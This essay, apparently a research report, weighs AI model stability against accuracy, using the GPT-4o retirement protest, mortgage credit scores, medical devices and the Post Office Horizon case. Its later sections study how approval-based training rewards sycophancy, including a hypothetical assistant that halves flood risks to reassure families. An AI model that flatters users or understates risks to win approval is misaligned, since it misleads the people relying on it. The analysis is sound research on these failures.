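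An anonymous developer also built a website where anyone could compare the two models blind. VentureBeat reports that a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. These people chose both to take part and to post, so their results are much weaker evidence than Surge AI's. Neither test found anything close to the strong preference for GPT-4o that the protest posts might suggest. GPT-4o's style appealed to many people, but much of the protest must have come from something that a blind test removes, such as users' history with the model or anger at losing it.

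Some users thought GPT-4o did their work better. VentureBeat quoted one person who accepted that GPT-5 was better for research and coding but preferred GPT-4o for inventing stories and characters. OpenAI also said that some subscribers had asked for more time to move their creative work. A novelist gains little from a 45% cut in factual errors, so GPT-4o may have been the better tool for that work.

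Other users thought GPT-5 was worse at reasoning too. In one comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, a user complains that the new version struggles with reasoning and sometimes contradicts itself. These users might have been right about their own tasks even if GPT-5 was better on average, since an update that raises a model's overall score can still make it reliably worse on some questions. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger thezvi points out that it was often unclear whether people were reacting to GPT-5 itself, its reasoning version or the router. A person whose hard question went to the quick model would reasonably have concluded that ChatGPT had got worse.

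User ratings of GPT-5 also varied with the version. *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* put GPT-5 Chat first on a leaderboard based on users' choices between pairs of replies. But Scale AI found on the same leaderboard that users ranked GPT-5 lower the more computation it used for reasoning, though this may not hold outside ordinary chat.

The disruption to people's routines is harder to measure. Few of the posts Lai studied were about productivity, but they may underrepresent people who use ChatGPT mainly for work, who have less reason to join a campaign whose posts are mostly about friendship. One creative professional did describe the sudden loss of GPT-4o as a huge blow to business.

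Familiarity may have affected far more people than attachment did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that only a very small percentage of users had intense relationships with a model, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. Futurism quoted him as adding that hundreds of millions of others "did get very used to" how ChatGPT responded. But this was his impression while defending a product launch, and neither Lai nor Wu counted familiarity as a separate reason.

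### How much of it was about predictability

Some users valued being able to predict what GPT-4o would do. Lai describes people who had learned its quirks, worked out how to phrase their requests and built routines around its typical replies. Like the experts in the assembly-line game, they lost the benefit of this knowledge when the model changed. The router made this worse because they could no longer tell which model would answer. Altman responded by promising that ChatGPT would show which model was answering.

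But neither study shows that this was a common motive. The nearest category in Wu's table is personal support and shared history, at 11.4%, which also covers the model's memory of past conversations and its help with everyday tasks. People can want a familiar companion without being able to predict what it will say, just as they enjoy talking to old friends who still surprise them.

GPT-4o was also a poor choice for anyone who wanted stability above all. It had changed repeatedly before August 2025, and its supporters mostly wanted the recent version they had been talking to, not the 2024 one. When OpenAI made the newer models warmer, most usage moved to them. This may be because people had wanted warmth, but they may also have gradually got used to the new models or never changed the default setting.

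Few protesters knowingly accepted more errors in exchange for predictability. The bluntest comment in Lai's study, "I don't care if your new model is smarter", came from someone who found GPT-5 unpleasant and was willing to give up some intelligence for a more pleasant model. Other protesters thought they were giving up nothing because GPT-4o was at least as capable.

Researchers disagree about how reasonable the protest was. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting it as grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". Lai gives more weight to users who had put effort into learning the model and lost the benefit of that effort. Each account can be true of different people, and both are consistent with the anger about choice. In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people accepted an imperfect model much more readily when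 they could change its answers even slightly. People may value an option they seldom use, which would explain why a large protest was followed by so little use of GPT-4o.

The case is more relevant to misaligned behaviour than to predictability. OpenAI regarded flattery and emotional reliance as faults in GPT-4o, and Wu notes that a member of its technical staff publicly called the model "insufficiently aligned". Some users wanted to keep the model partly because of the supportive manner linked to these faults. Their protest delayed its removal by six months, although OpenAI kept control of the decision.

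### Fixed versions and retirement dates

Business users can get more stability than people who use the ChatGPT app. Developers who build a product on an OpenAI model send it requests through an API, and each request names a model. The name "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to a snapshot from November 2024 that OpenAI does not update, while "chatgpt-4o-latest" referred to the version that ChatGPT was using. A company that names the snapshot can test a newer model on its own tasks and choose when to switch. The snapshot may still give different answers to the same question, but its personality and the kinds of mistakes it makes won't suddenly change.

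A company that stays on an old snapshot gives up later improvements, which is the clearest sign in this case that people will sacrifice something for stability. But businesses don't necessarily dislike new models. According to Altman, OpenAI's API revenue roughly doubled in the first 48 hours after GPT-5 came out. Some of the increase surely came from curiosity and testing, but developers were apparently quick to try the new model even when they could keep their old ones.

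Snapshots are temporary too. Turley said that the API and the enterprise plan already had timelines for retiring models, and that ordinary users now needed "some level of predictability when there's a major change". This kind of predictability is different from being able to predict a model's answers, because a user can know when a model will be retired without knowing how it will respond.

Platformer argued that users should get at least several months to move from one model to another, unless a model could cause a catastrophe. GPT-4o's users got 15 days, which is still useful for practical work. A small firm that spent 15 minutes retesting each of its 200 saved prompts could finish in 50 hours, or a little over six working days, and would then know which prompts to rewrite before the old model disappeared.

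Advance notice helps people less when they are attached to a model. Anthropic gave about two months' warning before it shut off three Claude 3 models in the summer of 2025, and some 200 people still gathered in a San Francisco warehouse to hold a funeral for Claude 3. The #keep4o campaign also grew after OpenAI announced the retirement date. The warning mainly gave these users time to campaign and say goodbye.

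The dispute also extended to the API. OpenAI said in January that nothing would change in the API "at this time", but it removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" on February 17, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. According to Wu, OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated model, but it had not released a matching snapshot by August 2026. Developers could still use the November 2024 version, but the later GPT-4o, which most of the protesters had known, was not available as a fixed version.

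## Institutions that kept a fixed or familiar system

Some public institutions have kept familiar systems for decades, far longer than a company can keep a snapshot of a language model. The clearest example is US mortgage lending. The regulator said in 2022 that two newer credit scores were more accurate than the old one, yet most new loans still relied on the old one in October 2026. People also resisted change in hurricane forecasting, medical devices and the UK Post Office's accounting software, but it is harder to show that they gave up accuracy for predictability.

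### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center openly seeks the kind of consistency that Burgeno and Joslyn tested with snowfall forecasts. Every six hours it forecasts a storm's position and wind speed at eight points in time over the next five days. *Improved "First-Guess" Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters* (Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues, 2024) explains that model developers often focus only on accuracy, while official forecasts "must also maintain continuity". Slides from the National Hurricane Conference (2017) warn that raw computer tracks offer no sense of continuity from one run to the next.

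The preference for predictable forecasts has a practical basis. If a storm's predicted landfall moves 80 miles west in the morning and 80 miles back in the afternoon, a county may start an evacuation and then have to call it off.

Moving slowly can also make a forecast more accurate, up to a point. Suppose the last official forecast has a typical error of 60 miles and the new model run has one of 50. If a forecaster gives the old forecast a weight of $w$ and the new run the rest, the mean squared error is

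$$w^2 \cdot 60^2 + (1-w)^2 \cdot 50^2 + 2w(1-w)\,\rho \cdot 60 \cdot 50$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors. With a correlation of 0.6, the best weight on the old forecast is 0.28, which brings the typical error down to 48 miles. Going halfway to the new run gives 49 miles, still slightly better than adopting it outright. But a forecaster who moves only a fifth of the way, to hide the size of the change, has a typical error of 55 miles. Some smoothing removes noise, and too much of it throws away news.

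Smoothing probably doesn't make the Center's track forecasts much less accurate on average. According to PreventionWeb's *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2025?*, the official track forecasts for the 2024 Atlantic season set accuracy records at every interval and beat each individual model in almost all cases. Forecasters also combine several models and add their own judgment, so these results don't prove that smoothing helped.

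An average can hide storms in which the forecasters were too slow to change their forecast. Anyone can look for these storms in the National Hurricane Center's public database of forecast errors and its annual verification reports. It would be useful to compare the official forecast with the newest models on days when the models shifted sharply.

### Locked medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before manufacturers can sell them. When it finalised new guidance on AI devices in December 2024, those on the market were still "locked", which Healthcare Dive defines as having an algorithm that can't change over time. A program that reads X-rays could in principle keep learning from each hospital's patients, but it would then no longer be the program the FDA had reviewed.

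Locking makes a device stable but not predictable, since a radiologist may not know which scans a locked program will misread. It also doesn't keep accuracy constant, because a hospital's patients and equipment change.

Manufacturers could still improve a locked device, but a significant change generally required a new application. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how often updates go wrong. Suppose a program misses 100 cancers a year and a new version would miss 80. A nine-month delay then costs 15 missed cancers. Suppose also that one update in ten is faulty and that the review would catch it. If a faulty update would cause $H$ extra missed cancers before somebody withdrew it, the review does more good than harm when

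$$0.1 \times H > 0.9 \times 15$$

or when $H$ is above 135. Hospitals that quickly discover missed cancers would withdraw a bad update long before it did that much damage, so they gain less from the review. Where the truth takes years to emerge, the case for locking is much stronger.

The FDA first raised the idea of a predetermined change control plan in a 2019 discussion paper. Under such a plan, a manufacturer describes in its original application the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application for each one. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which the FDA issued in August 2025, sets out the current rules for all three main routes to market. Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk,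 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

Regulators and manufacturers thus agree in advance how much a device may change, while allowing it to improve. Doctors can be less sure what to expect, because after an authorised update the device could still make mistakes on different patients than before, unless the plan also required tests on cases the old version got right.

It is unclear how much less accurate the locked devices were than updated versions would have been. The policy delayed better versions, but that is different from choosing a worse device over one already shown to be better. The preference for stability also came from a regulator responsible for safety, so it is weak evidence of what doctors or patients would have chosen.

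### The old FICO score

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under federal control, buy mortgages from US lenders and turn them into securities for investors. From the late 1990s they relied on one credit score, Classic FICO, which uses a person's borrowing record to estimate how likely they are to repay. The companies use the score to help decide which loans to buy and how much to charge for guaranteeing them.

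The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, began to consider a replacement for Classic FICO in 2014. FHFA's *Credit Score Request for Input* (2017) describes tests of two newer scores, FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0. The agency found "a slight increase in accuracy" but only marginal benefits from requiring a different score. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already assessed loans with their own software, which also used information such as income and assets and predicted defaults more precisely than any of the scores alone. Fannie Mae's software used Classic FICO only to check that borrowers met a minimum score. An inaccurate score therefore probably affected what a loan cost more than whether Fannie Mae would buy it.

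The gain was small, and changing the number would be costly because a whole industry had built its systems on it. Mortgage insurers expected to have to rebuild their pricing models and file new premiums with every state regulator. Investors would have to revise their models of when borrowers repay early. Industry groups told FHFA they would need at least 12 to 24 months.

They couldn't convert the new scores into old ones either. A score of 620 could mean a different risk of default under each model, and FHFA explained that adding or subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't fix this, because the models ranked borrowers differently. The industry was attached to the old score largely because it knew how borrowers with a given score behaved. An investor who knew how borrowers with a Classic FICO score of 680 had behaved for 15 years would have to learn the new score's meaning from new data.

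In 2018 Congress told FHFA to set up a process for approving new credit scores. That year the Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents lenders, asked for more analysis of how much new models would improve access to credit (*Credit Score Request for Input*, 2018). The process ended in October 2022, when FHFA (2022) approved VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T and said both were more accurate than Classic FICO. Both scores track how a borrower's debts change over time and count rent payments when the data exist.

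FHFA planned to retire Classic FICO at the end of 2025. MBA Newslink's *FHFA Updates Enterprise Credit Score Requirement Implementation* quotes the president of MBA, a lenders' association, thanking the agency for listening to its request for more time. In January 2025, FHFA postponed the change again, and its statement in Inman's *Rollout of new mortgage credit scoring models pushed back* (2025) cites industry feedback.

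### How much better the new scores are

Analysts often compare credit scores with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how well a score separates people who default from people who repay. If $F(s)$ is the share of a group that scores $s$ or less, then

$$KS = \max_s\left[F_{\text{default}}(s) - F_{\text{repay}}(s)\right]$$

For example, if 60% of defaulters and 20% of repayers score 680 or less, and no other cut-off gives a larger gap, the statistic is 40 percentage points.

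Estimates of the improvement vary widely. National Mortgage Professional's *FICO Fires Back* reports that the Urban Institute, a research organisation, put VantageScore 4.0 ahead of Classic FICO by 3.4% on similar measures. FICO claims that its own new score, FICO 10T, improves on Classic FICO by 18.8%. In the example, a 3.4% improvement would raise the statistic from 40 points to 41.4, and an 18.8% improvement would raise it to 47.5. Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants, of whom 2,000 would default, and rejects 20% of good borrowers whichever score it uses. It would avoid about 27 more defaults with the smaller improvement and about 150 more with the larger one.

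FICO and VantageScore both have money at stake. In *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics*, a study FICO commissioned from the consultancy Milliman, Glowacki and Huff (2026) found FICO 10T the most predictive on every measure they used. VantageScore called the study full of "statistical swindles", according to Hollier (2026) in *FICO, VantageScore Continue Battle*.

They also disagree about the data. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac typically avoided loans to people with Classic FICO scores under 620, so the records contain few borrowers rated as very risky. FICO argues that this makes Classic FICO look worse than it is. The objection is sound in principle. If the score correctly identified people who would have defaulted, most of them never got a loan, so the data leave out most of those correct predictions.

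Outsiders can at least examine the historical FICO 10T scores. Nunes (2026) reports in *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data* that on July 1, 2026, the two companies published scores covering roughly 2013 to 2025. Milliman has since repeated its comparison on 46 million mortgages from the new data.

### What finally moved lenders

FHFA announced in July 2025 that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0, but four months later Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still weren't accepting it. Inman's *Why Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Still Won't Accept VantageScore 4.0* (2025) explains that lenders were waiting for the fees for each score. A pilot with 50 lenders began in May 2026, and FHFA opened the score to everyone in September.

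The final push was more about price than accuracy. Bolivar (2026) reports in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* that FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, accused FICO of using its monopoly to raise the price of a score by 1,800% since 2020. On October 1, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began charging the same fees for a given score, whether it came from FICO or VantageScore. Until then, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore first.

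Lenders then adopted VantageScore quickly. Its share of newly securitised mortgages rose from 5% in September to more than 20% in October, according to company figures in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026). Rocket Mortgage, a large lender, made VantageScore the preferred score for loans sold directly to eligible borrowers and said that those who saved money with the score saved an average of $1,600 at closing. Many lenders, then, were not deeply attached to the familiar score, though some hesitated. An industry veteran quoted in *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026) expected the new score to take a long time to become standard.

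Their enthusiasm doesn't show that they wanted accuracy, however. An executive at another lender described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, which puts them in a cheaper band. FHFA had warned in 2017 that lenders with a choice might use whichever score was higher. If the two scores are equal on average and their differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $d$, always taking the higher one raises the average by

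$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,d$$

With a standard deviation of 40 points, that is 16 points. In this way, two accurate scores could produce a new systematic error in how the companies price risk. Not all borrowers gain from the new score. A loan originator quoted in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) says people with long credit histories, like her, tend to score lower on VantageScore than on Classic FICO.

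On November 24, 2026, FHFA announced target dates of December 2027 for starting a pilot of FICO 10T and September 2028 for retiring Classic FICO. If FHFA meets them, Classic FICO will have stayed in use for 14 years after the agency first considered replacing it, and almost six years after it approved two better scores.

In mortgage lending, an institution kept a less accurate system because people knew it and had built on it. The lost accuracy probably mattered little for each loan, and FHFA may have been right in 2017 that switching wasn't worth the disruption. That argument became weaker once the agency itself had found the newer scores more accurate. Lenders and their trade groups wanted more time, but some of the harm from waiting fell on people who had little borrowing history but always paid their rent.

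### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The UK Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system that involves no AI, in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon data, according to the Law Gazette. In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing, and had done so.

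A change in the law had made these prosecutions easier. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, argued for repeal when the Law Commission, an official law reform body, consulted on the rule. The commission agreed in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

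In theory, a defendant could overturn the presumption by showing that the software might have been faulty. The prosecution then had to prove that it had worked, as Harris (2025) explains. But a subpostmaster saw only one branch's accounts, while Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the records of known faults. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, subpostmasters who blamed the system couldn't establish that it was at fault.

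The presumption also answers the wrong question. Imagine 10,000 branches, in which ten subpostmasters steal in a given year and the software invents a shortfall in 20 other branches. It works correctly in 99.8% of branches, so a court could fairly call it reliable. Yet if the two kinds of shortfall look the same in the accounts, the probability that a shortfall reflects theft is only

$$\frac{10}{10 + 20} = \frac{1}{3}$$

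A court needs to know how often the computer is wrong in the cases that come to court, and a good record elsewhere can't show that.

A preference for predictability explains little of this. Subpostmasters couldn't foresee when Horizon would show a shortfall, and many insisted that the system was wrong. The Post Office lacked an independent check on Horizon, but it wasn't weighing this familiar system against a more accurate one.

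Institutional self-defence better explains why the Post Office stood by Horizon. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office warned that its main expert witness had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of, yet the organisation went on defending the system for years. When subpostmasters sued, it asked the judge, Fraser, to step down from the case. He refused, and an appeal judge, Sir Peter Coulson, denied the Post Office permission to appeal. *Coulson persuaded not to speak out over Post Office slur* (Rose, 2026) reports that Coulson's decision was still causing argument in November 2026. Admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have cast doubt on hundreds of convictions, and the Post Office had more to lose from admitting it with each person it prosecuted.

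The presumption itself arose for a different reason. The old rule could defeat a sound prosecution on a technicality, and lawmakers wanted trials to run more smoothly. This motive is closer to a preference for settled procedure, and it still matters. Gazette.ie's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the Ministry of Justice's concern that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device works could slow cases down.

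The ministry has said that the scandal proved the presumption flawed. In January 2025 it published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which asked for evidence on what should replace the presumption. BCS, the professional body for computing, called the presumption increasingly unfit, and the lawyer Stephen Mason proposed a regularly updated code of practice for judges and lawyers, according to Computer Weekly. The consultation closed that April, and in September 2026 the government's page still listed no outcome, so the presumption appears to remain in force.

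### Whether outsiders could see the truth

The four cases differ in how soon the right answer appears and who gets to see it.

| System | When the right answer appears | Who can check it | Accuracy lost by resisting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane forecasts | Within five days | Anyone | Little or none on average |
| Locked medical devices | Days to years after a diagnosis | Mainly hospitals and manufacturers | Unknown |
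| Classic FICO | Over several years, for approved loans only | Anyone with the published loan data | Some, probably little per loan |
| Horizon | After an investigation of the software | For years, only the Post Office and Fujitsu | No rival system to compare, but hundreds of wrongful convictions |

The worst harm occurred where outsiders could see least, and hurricane forecasters, whose errors become public within a week, have the best record. Four cases can't establish a rule, and these differ in other ways. Hurricane forecasters have no reason to hide errors that everyone can see, but the Post Office faced compensation claims, which gave it a reason to hide its errors.

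The mortgage case also shows that knowing a system is more accurate isn't enough to get it adopted. FHFA published its finding that the new scores were more accurate, but nothing changed for almost four years because no lender could switch until Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted a new score, and they needed insurers and investors to be ready too. The subpostmasters, by contrast, had every reason to expose the errors but lacked the evidence, which was in someone else's files.

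## How steady misaligned behaviour could last

A steady error in an AI system could last even if nobody wanted it to, because users may not notice it and may dislike the correction. Suppose homeowners ask an AI assistant how likely their house is to flood, and it always gives half the true figure. Its developer wanted accurate answers, but the people who rated its answers during training preferred reassuring ones, so the behaviour is misaligned. A family whose house has a 2% chance of flooding each year hears 1% and decides not to buy insurance.

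The argument that this error could last has six steps:

1. The assistant errs in the same direction every time. The evidence that models make such errors is experimental. Tan, Sun and colleagues found repeated errors in large language models as well as small ones.
2. Users adapt to its answers. The family plans its budget without an insurance premium. The evidence here is observed: GPT-4o's users built routines around its typical replies, and mortgage investors built models around Classic FICO.
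3. Users seldom learn the truth. A house with a 2% yearly risk has an 82% chance of staying dry for ten years, compared with 90% for a 1% risk, so the family can't tell from experience which figure is right. In experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people without feedback followed an adviser that was always wrong as readily as one that was always right, and the 1993 flight simulation found that people check a steady machine less. How often real users go without feedback is mostly conjecture.
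4. A correction feels like a fault. When a new version says 2%, the family thinks the assistant has become alarmist. The evidence is experimental but indirect. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that people rated a more accurate but less agreeable assistant as less respectful and less satisfying, but participants did not see an assistant they knew change.
5. Complaints and ratings reach the developer, who acts on them. This has been observed at OpenAI, which used thumbs-up ratings in training and brought GPT-4o back within days of the protests.
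6. The developer tests the next version against the old one and keeps the flaw. Training a new model to imitate an old one can copy its mistakes, but it is conjecture that any developer has preserved misaligned behaviour this way.

No study found so far follows one error through all six steps. The whole chain may be much less likely than any single step. If each step had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, all six would happen only about 26% of the time.

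The argument also requires that people have adapted to the assistant's answers without knowing that they are wrong. Players of the assembly-line game, by contrast, learned where Marvin failed because they saw every right answer. A family that knew the assistant reported half the true flood risk could double the figure, and the error would do no harm.

An error can last even if nobody resists change, though. If nobody discovers that the flood figures are too low, nobody tries to correct them. Users' preference for predictable behaviour matters only once someone has found the error and the developer could fix it.

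### How much of AI's error is steady

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to be mostly erratic, which would undermine the argument's first assumption, that misaligned behaviour is steady. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Even among attempts at the same exam question, those with longer reasoning were more erratic but about as accurate.

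As the Qwen3 models got larger, their remaining errors became steadier on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to become more erratic, though this trend was noisy. Everyday advice may often be closer to the easy questions, so a large model's mistakes in such advice could well be steady.

The researchers also believe that the training behind these results had aimed at roughly the right thing. They divide steady error into two parts:

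$$\text{steady error} = (\text{average behaviour} - \text{training goal}) + (\text{training goal} - \text{intended goal})$$

Suppose the true flood risk is 2%, raters are happiest with an answer of 1%, and the assistant says 1.2% on average. Its steady error is −0.8 percentage points, because its answer is 0.2 points above the one raters prefer, which is itself 1 point below the true risk. A more capable model that learned to please the raters perfectly would say 1%, and its error would grow to −1 point. Hägele and colleagues worry that as models improve and other errors shrink, a badly specified training goal would become the main source of error. Their prediction of erratic failures is therefore least reassuring for systems trained on approval.

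Making an AI more consistent can also leave it with mostly steady error. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the steady error stayed the same. If an assistant's mean squared error is half steady error and half variance, averaging 32 answers removes almost half of the total, and steady error makes up 97% of the rest. The averaged answers are more accurate, but a user who repeats the question will see almost none of the disagreement that might have made them suspicious.

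### How training on approval rewards flattery

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this process makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

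In their idealised version of the process, training changes the probability of an answer $y$ from $p_0(y)$ to

$$p(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every answer that agrees with the user scores $\Delta$ points more than every answer that corrects them, the formula reduces to

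$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta\Delta}$$

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before training, and $\beta\Delta = 1$. After training, it agrees 54% of the time. If the reward model instead scored corrections higher by the same margin, the share would fall to 14%. A chatbot that started at 1% would rise only to 2.7%, so this bias raises agreement most where the chatbot gave mixed answers before training.

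Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that accepted the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that accepted the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

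This preference also predicted how the chatbot's behaviour would change. The researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers increased the share that accepted the user's mistake on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and reduced it on the others. A model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

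This is good evidence that approval training can reward flattery, but it doesn't show how often commercial chatbots flatter, because the researchers used public reward models and instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting replies. On most questions the reward models scored the correction higher, so approval training often improves accuracy too.

Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will produce more flattery if the person who asked the question also rates the answer, since that person is especially likely to share the mistake, but they did not test this. Thumbs-up buttons collect ratings from the person who asked, so a family that hopes its house is safe would rate the answer that reassured it. OpenAI thought these buttons had contributed to the update that made GPT-4o more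 flattering.

### How people rate an assistant that disagrees

Naveed and Fain created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy above agreement, and two flattered users to different degrees. They first tested whether each version would keep to the truth when a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers. The version that put accuracy first scored 81.9%, the one with no special instructions 59.6%, and the more flattering of the other two 8.7%.

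They then randomly assigned people to one of the four versions. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The flattering versions did not score detectably higher than the ordinary one.

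The lower ratings may reflect the accurate version's manner more than its accuracy. It was instructed to stay respectful but also to point out problems and disagree where appropriate. Neither task revealed a right answer that could prove it correct. Its users were more likely than the ordinary version's to lose confidence in their opinions, but they didn't change those opinions significantly more often, and their final emails were not significantly better or worse.

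People also choose flattery when they can compare the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, well above the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

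In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants in two studies rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality than replies that didn't flatter. The researchers warn that this could give developers a reason to keep flattery despite its risks.

These findings support the idea that a correction can feel like a fault when it replaces agreement with criticism. They are weaker evidence that it feels that way when only a number changes. A family that sees its flood risk rise from 1% to 2% might be annoyed, or might assume that the assistant has newer data. The students in the snowfall experiments trusted a changed forecast that proved right at least as much as an unchanged one that proved wrong. But they learned how much snow fell, while the family may wait decades for a flood.

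### Rules and judgment in developers' documents

When a developer publishes a document describing how its models should behave, people can judge a new model against that document and not only against the previous version. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published such documents, which balance rules and judgment differently.

Anthropic relies most on judgment. Askell and colleagues explain in its constitution that a narrow rule can have broad effects on a model. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't help, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A flood assistant with a strict rule to quote the official map would have a similar weakness, because it would repeat the map's errors wherever the map was out of date.

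Anthropic also wants its Claude models to avoid flattery and to encourage only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. It asks them to prioritise not undermining human oversight, partly because flawed training could leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views that people would need to correct "before they proliferate". Anthropic's constitution covers only its mainline, general-access Claude models, so some specialised models may not fully fit it.

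OpenAI's Model Spec uses more explicit rules. It has hard rules that users and developers can't override, and defaults that they can. OpenAI says the defaults help people anticipate what a model will do. Users can change the tone without saying so directly, but only an explicit instruction can change the default of truthfulness. The assistant should be warm, but it shouldn't tell white lies that could amount to flattery.

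OpenAI argues that more intelligent models will still need rules, because intelligence doesn't settle which values should take priority when they conflict. Publishing the rules also forces the company to make changes openly and helps users tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". The flood assistant's low figures would plainly be a bug under a rule of truthfulness, but someone would have to know the true risk to see that the assistant was breaking the rule.

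Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is 37 pages long and will guide model development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

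Microsoft's rule about failing a task openly sacrifices some performance to make a model easier to control. OpenAI's defaults sacrifice less, because users can change them. Anthropic's preference for judgment makes a model somewhat less predictable, though Anthropic also sees a case for firm rules where people could exploit a model's flexibility.

Broad principles make a steady flaw harder to prove. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, notes that many parts of the constitution are broad principles rather than clear-cut rules, though it also praises the document's detail and concrete examples. Two reviewers might disagree about whether a gently worded flood warning shows care for the user or flatters them. A precise rule would settle that disagreement, but if the rule were wrong, a model could follow it perfectly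 and make the same mistake every time.

### Why steady errors may be easier to remove

A steady error is easier to find in testing than a rare one. If the assistant halves every flood risk, a tester with one reliable figure can catch the error on the first question. A tester needs about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing a dangerously wrong answer that occurs once in 1,000 questions. Confirming that a fix has worked takes just as many questions.

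This advantage disappears if nobody tests the right situation. The assistant might halve the risk only for people who say they love the house and hope it is safe. A tester who asked neutrally would get the correct 2% every time. Researchers who study flattery therefore often ask the same question with and without a hint of what the user believes. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

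Another reason for optimism is that people punish errors they can see. Participants in the forecasting experiments turned away from a model after watching it make mistakes, and ChatGPT's users noticed the flattering update within days. Flattery can also reduce trust. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) compared 50 people who used ordinary ChatGPT for a task with 50 who used a version built to flatter them. Shapira and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that assistants seem less trustworthy when they rarely challenge mistaken premises.

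But people often can't see the errors that matter most here. Supervisors in the simulated control experiment overlooked an automated system's misses far more often than its false alarms. A family that buys insurance and never has a flood may decide that the 2% figure was a false alarm, while a family that is told 1% and never has a flood has no reason to complain. Users who punish only the errors they notice could therefore push a developer towards understating risks.

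Making an AI less consistent would be a poor way to prevent steady errors, because erratic behaviour is also a hazard. An operator can plan around a fault that always appears in the same place, which isn't possible if it could appear anywhere. An agent that has a 1% chance of taking a random harmful action at each step has a 63% chance of taking at least one over 100 steps. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent often can't undo what it has done in the real world, so averaging several attempts isn't always possible.

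### Remedies

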